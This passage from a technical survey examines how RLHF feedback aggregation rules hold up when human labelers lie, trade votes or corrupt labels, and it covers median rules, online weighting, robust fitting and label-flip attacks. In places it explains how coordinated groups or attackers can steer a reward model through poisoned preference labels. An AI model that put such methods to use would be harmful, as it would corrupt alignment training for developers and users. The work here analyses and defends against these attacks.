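The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. A developer who ignored the labelers and always predicted 50% would have a squared error of 0.25, so their average regret could never exceed 0.25. The new rule's bound drops below 0.25 only after 116 rounds with five labelers, or 332 rounds with 100 labelers. At one round a week, 332 rounds take more than six years. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

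The best single labeler can also be a low standard, because the plain average of many labelers may be more accurate than any one of them if their errors are independent. The result about plain averaging shows only that it can go badly wrong.

Hao and Duan's simulation used Reddit posts and pairs of machine-written summaries, with 50 prompts per round. They generated the labelers' preferences and the users' choices at random, so the content of the summaries had no effect on the weights. With five labelers and 100 rounds, more accurate labelers ended up with higher weights. With 100 labelers, average regret fell toward zero under the new rule but not under the average or the median. These results agree with the theory, but the simulation doesn't test how real labelers would behave.

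### Weight, share of weight and the policy itself

Hao and Duan call the median untruthful, although Moulin proved that it is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. The results differ because Hao and Duan's labelers want weight, while people with single-peaked preferences want an outcome close to their own ideal. In Hao and Duan's analysis, only the labeler whose report is the median gets any weight. Suppose four labelers report 0.3 and the fifth believes 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 can't be the median, so the fifth labeler would get no weight. If the fifth also reports 0.3, all five have an equal chance of being selected. The group can therefore settle on any number, whatever its members believe.

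Moulin's voters want the outcome to be close to their own ideal. They would gain nothing by copying the others, because the median is 0.3 either way. Using the median of reward parameters in one-shot training also assumes that labelers care about the outcome, so Hao and Duan's result doesn't count against it.

Their own rule has the opposite weakness. They introduce labelers as people who want to pull the system toward their own preferences, but their model assumes labelers care only about their weight. Suppose five labelers have equal weights early in a run of 100 rounds, so α is about 0.12. Four report 0.3, and the fifth, who believes 0.7, wants the average to be as high as possible. If the fifth labeler reports honestly, the average is 0.38. Reporting 1 instead raises it to 0.44. The lie adds 0.09 to the fifth labeler's expected squared error, which lowers their weight by about 1%.

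Halving an exaggeration halves its effect on the average but cuts the expected penalty to a quarter, so a labeler who cares about the policy can gain by exaggerating at least slightly. In the last round, the labeler has no future weight to lose. The rule is therefore not strategyproof in the sense used for the earlier rules, where labelers judge the outcome by the resulting policy.

Even labelers who care only about influence may have a reason to lie, because influence depends on a labeler's share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same update is not truthful for people who want a larger share. Suppose there are 100 labelers, α is 0.2, and 99 of them report 0. The last one thinks the chance is 50%. If the outcome is 1, the other 99 each lose a fifth of their weight, so any weight the last labeler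 keeps is a larger share of the total. The last labeler therefore benefits more from being accurate when the outcome is 1, and the best report is about 55%. The gain from lying is less than 0.1% of the labeler's expected share.

Freeman and colleagues fix the problem by comparing each person's error with the weighted average error of the group:

new share = old share × (1 − α × (own error − weighted average error)).

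The shares add up to 1, and each person's new share falls linearly with their own error, so honest reporting is again their best strategy. Total regret is at most 2√(T ln N), slightly below Hao and Duan's bound. On real forecasts of American football games, the corrected rule had almost the same regret as the original update when both received the same reports.

This guarantee covers people who care only about their share in the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule with vanishing average regret that is exactly truthful for people who want to be selected in any future round. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √(TN). With 100 labelers, √N is 10, while the √(ln N) in the other bounds is about 2.1.

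### Traffic reports and radio channels

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, May 2026) applied the same update to questions with factual answers. In one example, a navigation app asks drivers whether a route is congested and later checks their reports against road sensors. In another, a platform asks whether a radio channel is in use and checks afterwards.

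Workers now want influence or payment, and the paper still measures both by total expected weight. This measure fits payment better, because workers paid in proportion to their weight have no reason to care about their share of the total. The problem that Freeman and colleagues found therefore doesn't arise with such payments.

In its main analysis, the paper no longer says that workers would lie under the median. It cites Moulin's result and criticizes the median only for its regret, although the conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods. The paper also shows that workers can gain by lying under other common ways of adjusting weights. One method infers the correct answer from the workers' agreement with each other, so workers gain by reporting what they expect the majority to report. Another, Hedge, multiplies each weight by e^(−η × squared error), so workers can gain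 by risking a larger error for a chance at a very small one. With η = 1, a worker who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting about 81%.

Hao and Duan add three guarantees:

- **Newcomers.** A more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established worker. This can be slow. With five workers and 500 rounds, if the established worker has ten times the newcomer's weight and a squared error 0.1 higher, the bound is 431 rounds.
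- **Faulty checks.** If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from their belief by at most ε. With a 5% error rate, someone who believes 90% should report 86%. The bound on average regret rises by 2ε, so it no longer approaches zero.
- **One worker per round.** A second rule asks only one worker in each round, chosen with probability proportional to weight. It increases the penalty for errors by workers it rarely picks, and keeps every weight above a minimum, β. The paper states that total regret still grows no faster than √T.

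The proof of the last guarantee has an error. It uses the fact that β is at most ½ to replace 1/N with 2β/N in an upper bound, but this makes the bound smaller, and the step is valid only if the bound stays at least as large. The guarantee itself fails if even the best worker makes errors, as any honest forecaster of uncertain events does. Everyone's weight then falls to nearly β over a long enough run, and the platform picks all workers about equally often. If some workers are less accurate than others, regret grows in proportion to T.

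This problem doesn't appear in the simulations because the best of the five workers gave reports within 0.1 of the truth. The second worker's reports were close to 50%, and the other three leaned toward the wrong answer every time. When all five workers reported every round, the best worker's share of the weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds. When only one worker reported per round, the best worker's chance of being picked reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

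Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2 to classify radio channels as busy or idle, using a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions. The experiment had 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. Their rule had the highest win rate of the methods compared, and the median came second. The win rate is the share of test questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original GPT-2 got wrong. It doesn't count questions that only the original GPT-2 answered correctly, so it can overstate the improvement. The reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment didn't test whether people would be honest.

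### When people want different things

Sensors can show whether a road was congested, and later choices can show which response users liked, but neither can establish which response is better when people permanently disagree about values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs, whereas Hao and Duan's rule treats both as error.

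Their 2024 model uses one number for both how much a labeler prefers a response and how likely the labeler thinks users are to prefer it. These can be very different. Suppose 60% of users will always prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and each outcome is the choice of a randomly selected user.

| Labeler's report for the blunt answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1, because the labeler prefers it | 0.40 |
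| 0, because the labeler prefers the gentle one | 0.60 |
| 0.6, as a forecast of users' choices | 0.24 |

With α = 0.12, after 100 rounds the labeler who prefers the gentle answer has about 8% of the expected weight of the one who prefers the blunt answer, and about 1% of the forecaster's. The first two labelers were wrong only about what other people like. To keep their weight, labelers have to predict the majority's preferences instead of reporting their own. If the developer records the majority's choice as the outcome each time, the best report is 1, and the preferences of the 40% disappear from the training data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent some social groups.

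Low regret therefore doesn't imply high welfare. In the recipe example where 30% of people need allergy warnings, a perfect forecaster reports a 30% chance that a user will prefer the answer with warnings. If the chatbot then follows the majority, it leaves the warnings out, although including them would give higher welfare. The rule correctly identifies the labeler who best predicts users' choices, but those choices don't show how much users care.

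Treating users' choices as the correct answer also moves the incentive problem from labelers to users. Unlike road sensors, users can give dishonest feedback to steer the chatbot, and the rule has no later outcome to check that feedback against.

Without an observable outcome, a developer can compare labelers with each other. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed payments for comparisons that nobody can verify. Suppose one labeler compares responses A and B, while two others compare C with B and C with A. If she marks A as better, she earns money when the others prefer C to B and A to C, and loses the same amount when they prefer B to C and C to A. Marking B reverses the payments. If she prefers A, she should expect others to rate A highly and B poorly, so she can expect to earn more by answering honestly, as long as the others are honest too.

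This works because Chen and colleagues assume that everyone's comparisons are noisy readings of the same underlying ranking. Without that assumption, a labeler who knows that most people rank the responses differently could earn more by labeling the way the majority would.

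## Groups that coordinate their labels

Every guarantee so far concerns a labeler who acts alone. Labelers who know each other can also coordinate their labels, and a rule that gives each of them a reason to be honest may still let them gain by misreporting together. A rule is group strategyproof if no group can misreport together in a way that makes every member better off, whatever the other labelers report.

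*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, credits Moulin with showing that strategyproofness and group strategyproofness are equivalent for single-peaked preferences on one line. The median rule for rewards is also group strategyproof when there is only one feature. If the median weight is negative, only people who want less of the feature could change its sign, and they would lose by doing so. With two features, groups can manipulate the rule by trading votes.

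### Trading votes under the median rule

Suppose a chatbot has two independent settings that each range from −1 to 1: how often it cites sources and how often it asks follow-up questions. The hyperrectangle condition holds, and the developer knows every reported parameter exactly.

| Labeler | Weight on sources | Weight on questions | Utility if all are honest | Utility if Amir and Bea trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
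| Amir | 5 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Bea | −1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | −6 | 6 |

With honest reports, both medians are −1 and the developer turns both settings down to −1. If Amir and Bea each report (5, 5), both medians are 5 and the developer turns both settings up to 1. Amir accepts questions he mildly dislikes to get the sources he wants, and Bea does the reverse.

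If Amir alone lied, the chatbot would ask more questions without citing more sources, and his utility would fall from −4 to −6. The example therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues, which covers one labeler at a time. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that the coordinate-wise median is also strategyproof but not group strategyproof when each person wants the outcome to be close to their own target.

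The trade raises total welfare from −6 to 6, or from −2 to 2 per person, which is the highest achievable. The median rule ignores how much people care about each setting, but the trade makes the outcome partly reflect this, because Amir and Bea each give up a setting they care little about.

But Amir and Bea have no reason to check how their trade affects Carl. If his parameter were (−6, −6), honest reports would give him 12 and the three of them a total of 4. Amir and Bea would gain as much from trading as before, but Carl would drop to −12 and the total to −4. Trading raises welfare here only if Carl's weight on each setting is closer to zero than −4.

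Trading can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose there are three labelers and six settings, two for each pair of labelers. Each pair is in the position of Amir and Bea on its own two settings, and the third labeler has a weight of −6 on both. Everyone gains 8 from each of their two trades and loses 24 from the trade between the other two, so everyone's utility falls from 4 to −4.

A trade is also hard to enforce. Once Amir has reported a positive weight on questions, Bea does better by breaking the deal. She gets her questions without the sources, for a utility of 6 instead of 4, and Amir ends up with −6. Because the rule is strategyproof for individuals, honesty is the best choice for each trader whatever the other does. Keeping labels private makes it harder for traders to check on each other, but this protection is weaker if the same people label together for months and can punish anyone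 who breaks a deal.

### What a group's size gives it

A group can also influence the policy through its size, without lying. Suppose every member of a group wants more of one feature, which runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the average level of the feature under random dictatorship with equal odds and under the median rule.

| Group's share of labelers | Random dictatorship, all others opposed | Median, all others opposed | Random dictatorship, 45% of others agree | Median, 45% of others agree |
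|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.92 | −1 | −0.06 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |

Under random dictatorship, a group's influence grows steadily with its size. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the expected result is a weighted average of the labelers' ideal results, so each extra 1% of labelers moves the feature by 0.02. Pooled fitting followed by sampling behaves similarly when labels contain no noise, except that a group's weight is its share of the labels on each query. Under the median, a group has no effect on a feature until it tips the majority, and then it decides the feature. A group with more than half of the labelers decides every feature, while a smaller group decides only those on which the other labelers are closely divided. If 45% of the others agree with it, the group needs only about 9% of all labelers.

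If all the members want the same things, they can't gain by lying under either rule, because reporting honestly already puts all their votes in the direction they want. The same is true of one person who secretly controls several accounts. The extra accounts still give that person more votes, so the developer needs identity checks rather than a different aggregation rule.

Under random dictatorship, members with different preferences can still both gain by misreporting together. In the first example, honest reports put each setting at −1/3 on average, which gives Amir and Bea −4/3 each. If both report (5, 5), the average rises to 1/3 and they get 4/3 each. A fixed dictatorship is group strategyproof when the developer knows the reports exactly, because nobody else has any influence and the dictator already gets their best policy.

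Under the manipulable rules, like-minded groups can gain more from lying than individuals can. In the earlier three-response example, if the developer uses pooled fitting and the system always gives the top response, a group with more than a third of the labelers could make its favorite win by ranking the main rival last. When the developer averages separately fitted rewards, the possible loss of average welfare grows in proportion to the group's share of the labelers. If reward parameters and feature vectors have a length of at most 1, a group of 5% can reduce average welfare by up to 0.2, compared with 0.004 for one liar among a thousand. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a group's size may hardly matter. If the sorting algorithm gives a small group its own reward model, and the members all understate their preferences as Ruth did, the policy may serve that group alone.

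Groups can also exploit rules that score labelers against later outcomes. Under the rule from Hao and Duan, suppose two labelers with equal weights are paid in proportion to their weight and agree to split the money. One believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the other believes 80%. If both report 70%, their combined squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 when the event happens and from 1.00 to 0.98 when it doesn't, so they earn more either way. The average report stays at 70%, so there is no immediate harm, but the developer no longer learns which of them is better informed.

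For learned voting rules, An and Du suggest modeling coalitions of limited size whose members have limited information and don't always reason perfectly.

### Corrupted labels

Research on corrupted labels, by contrast, limits how many labels can be wrong, but not who made them wrong or why.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes the labels, the features of the responses or both in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. It also assumes that the remaining labels come from a single true reward function. Apart from pessimism, the method has little in common with the median rule, which Debmalya Mandal also helped propose.

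The developer first fits the reward model while ignoring a fraction ε of the data. To do this, the developer fits a reward to the comparisons, drops those that this reward makes least probable, refits to the rest and repeats. (If the features may be corrupted too, the developer filters out unusual ones beforehand.) In the general version of the method, the developer then chooses a policy pessimistically, as in Pessimistic Social Welfare.

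The resulting bound on suboptimality rises with ε, at a rate that depends on coverage. With good coverage of every feature, the bound is nearly proportional to ε, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the bound to about a quarter of its original value. Under two weaker conditions, the bound is proportional to √ε or to the fourth root of ε, and the same reduction in corruption cuts it to about 50% or 71% of its original value, respectively.

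In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), Bukharin, Hong and colleagues treat bad labels as rare outliers. Each label gets its own correction term, and a penalty on the total size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. They prove that this method recovers the true reward and identifies the outliers if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. A steady 5% of bad labels doesn't meet this condition, because the share has to shrink toward zero.

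Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks with three models of labeling error, which they call stochastic, myopic and irrational. The method beat ordinary fitting in every case except one, where only 6.25% of the training data was corrupted. None of the simulated labelers mislabeled data to influence the policy.

Later papers mostly keep the limit on the amount of corruption but change the setting. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) adds privacy protection for labelers. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) addresses bad labels, policies that exploit errors in the reward model, and overly long answers together. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents that act in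 a shared environment, with separate preference labels for each. Its guarantee, proportional to √ε, limits how far the agents' behavior is from an equilibrium, so it concerns the agents' incentives rather than the labelers'.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) let labels arrive one at a time, with at most C flipped over K rounds. Their bound on total regret has two main terms, one that grows with √K even if every label is genuine and one proportional to C. If C grows more slowly than K, average regret per round still approaches zero. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who flips a limited number of labels to steer training toward a particular policy. The training method it studies fits the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model.

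### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A rule can resist corrupted reports and still reward lying. Suppose five people want answers of 100, 150, 200, 350 and 400 words, and the developer drops the lowest and highest reports and averages the rest. No single report can push the result outside the range of the other four. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 233 words. But the person who wants 200 words can get that result by reporting 100 instead, because the average becomes (100 + 150 + 350) / 3 = 200.

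El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a much stronger version for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported vectors. Researchers often use it to protect machine learning from malicious participants, because a colluding minority cannot move it wherever they want. Yet for any factor, however large, there are reports from the other voters that let a single voter bring the result that many times closer to their own target by lying. These extreme cases require the target to be in a very precise place. When there are many voters and their reports come from a smooth distribution, the possible gain is limited.

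Conversely, a strategyproof rule can be fragile. Suppose 1,000 people label equally often, and the developer follows a fixed dictator whose parameter can be recovered exactly. Nobody gains by lying, but an attacker who changes the dictator's labels, which are 0.1% of the data, controls the policy. The median rule is less fragile because a minority can't push the median weight outside the range of everyone else's weights. But the policy depends only on the median's sign, so if 50.5% of the other labelers want less of a feature, saboteurs making up just over 1% of all labelers can reverse the decision.

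Strategyproofness limits how much a labeler can gain by lying, while robustness to corruption limits how much worse the policy can get. These amounts can differ widely, as when Vera gained only 0.1 from a lie that destroyed about 90% of the achievable welfare. Work on corruption also assumes that most of the data is genuine, whereas a strategyproof rule has to give each labeler a reason to be honest even if all the others lie.

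Robust methods also assume a single true reward that determines which labels are wrong. Suppose 90% of labelers always mark the recipe without allergy warnings as better, and the other 10%, who have allergies, always mark the one with warnings as better. A developer who expects 10% of labels to be corrupted and drops those that fit worst will drop every label from the people with allergies. This would be correct if there were one right answer, but when people want different things, it excludes the honest preferences of a minority.

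### Evidence that people try to steer AI systems

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people will mislabel pairs of responses to steer a reward model toward their own ends. The simulations described earlier show what strategic behavior could achieve, not how common it is. The same is true of the experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), in which two coordinated groups alter their own data to influence language-model classifiers and recommender systems. The groups' success depends partly on their sizes and on how their aims differ.

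Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes could change a feedback-trained model's behavior for everyone.

The best evidence about motives comes from a bargaining experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. They responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

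The people training the AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, while the two groups treated larger offers alike. In a second experiment, people training the AI also rejected unfair offers more often, even when only strangers would meet the AI. The stakes were low. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

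*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five studies. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything.

These people changed their behavior to influence an AI, but not to enrich themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this more directly by having participants train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more right away and taught the AI to accept low offers later, in some cases from the participants themselves.

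Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what the developer wants to learn. Someone who rejects $3 to make an AI fairer misleads the developer about what they would normally accept, but honestly shows how they think the AI should behave. Developers using RLHF usually ask for the second. The experiments therefore suggest that people will pay a little to shape an AI's behavior, but don't show that people will mark a response they like less as better to get their way.
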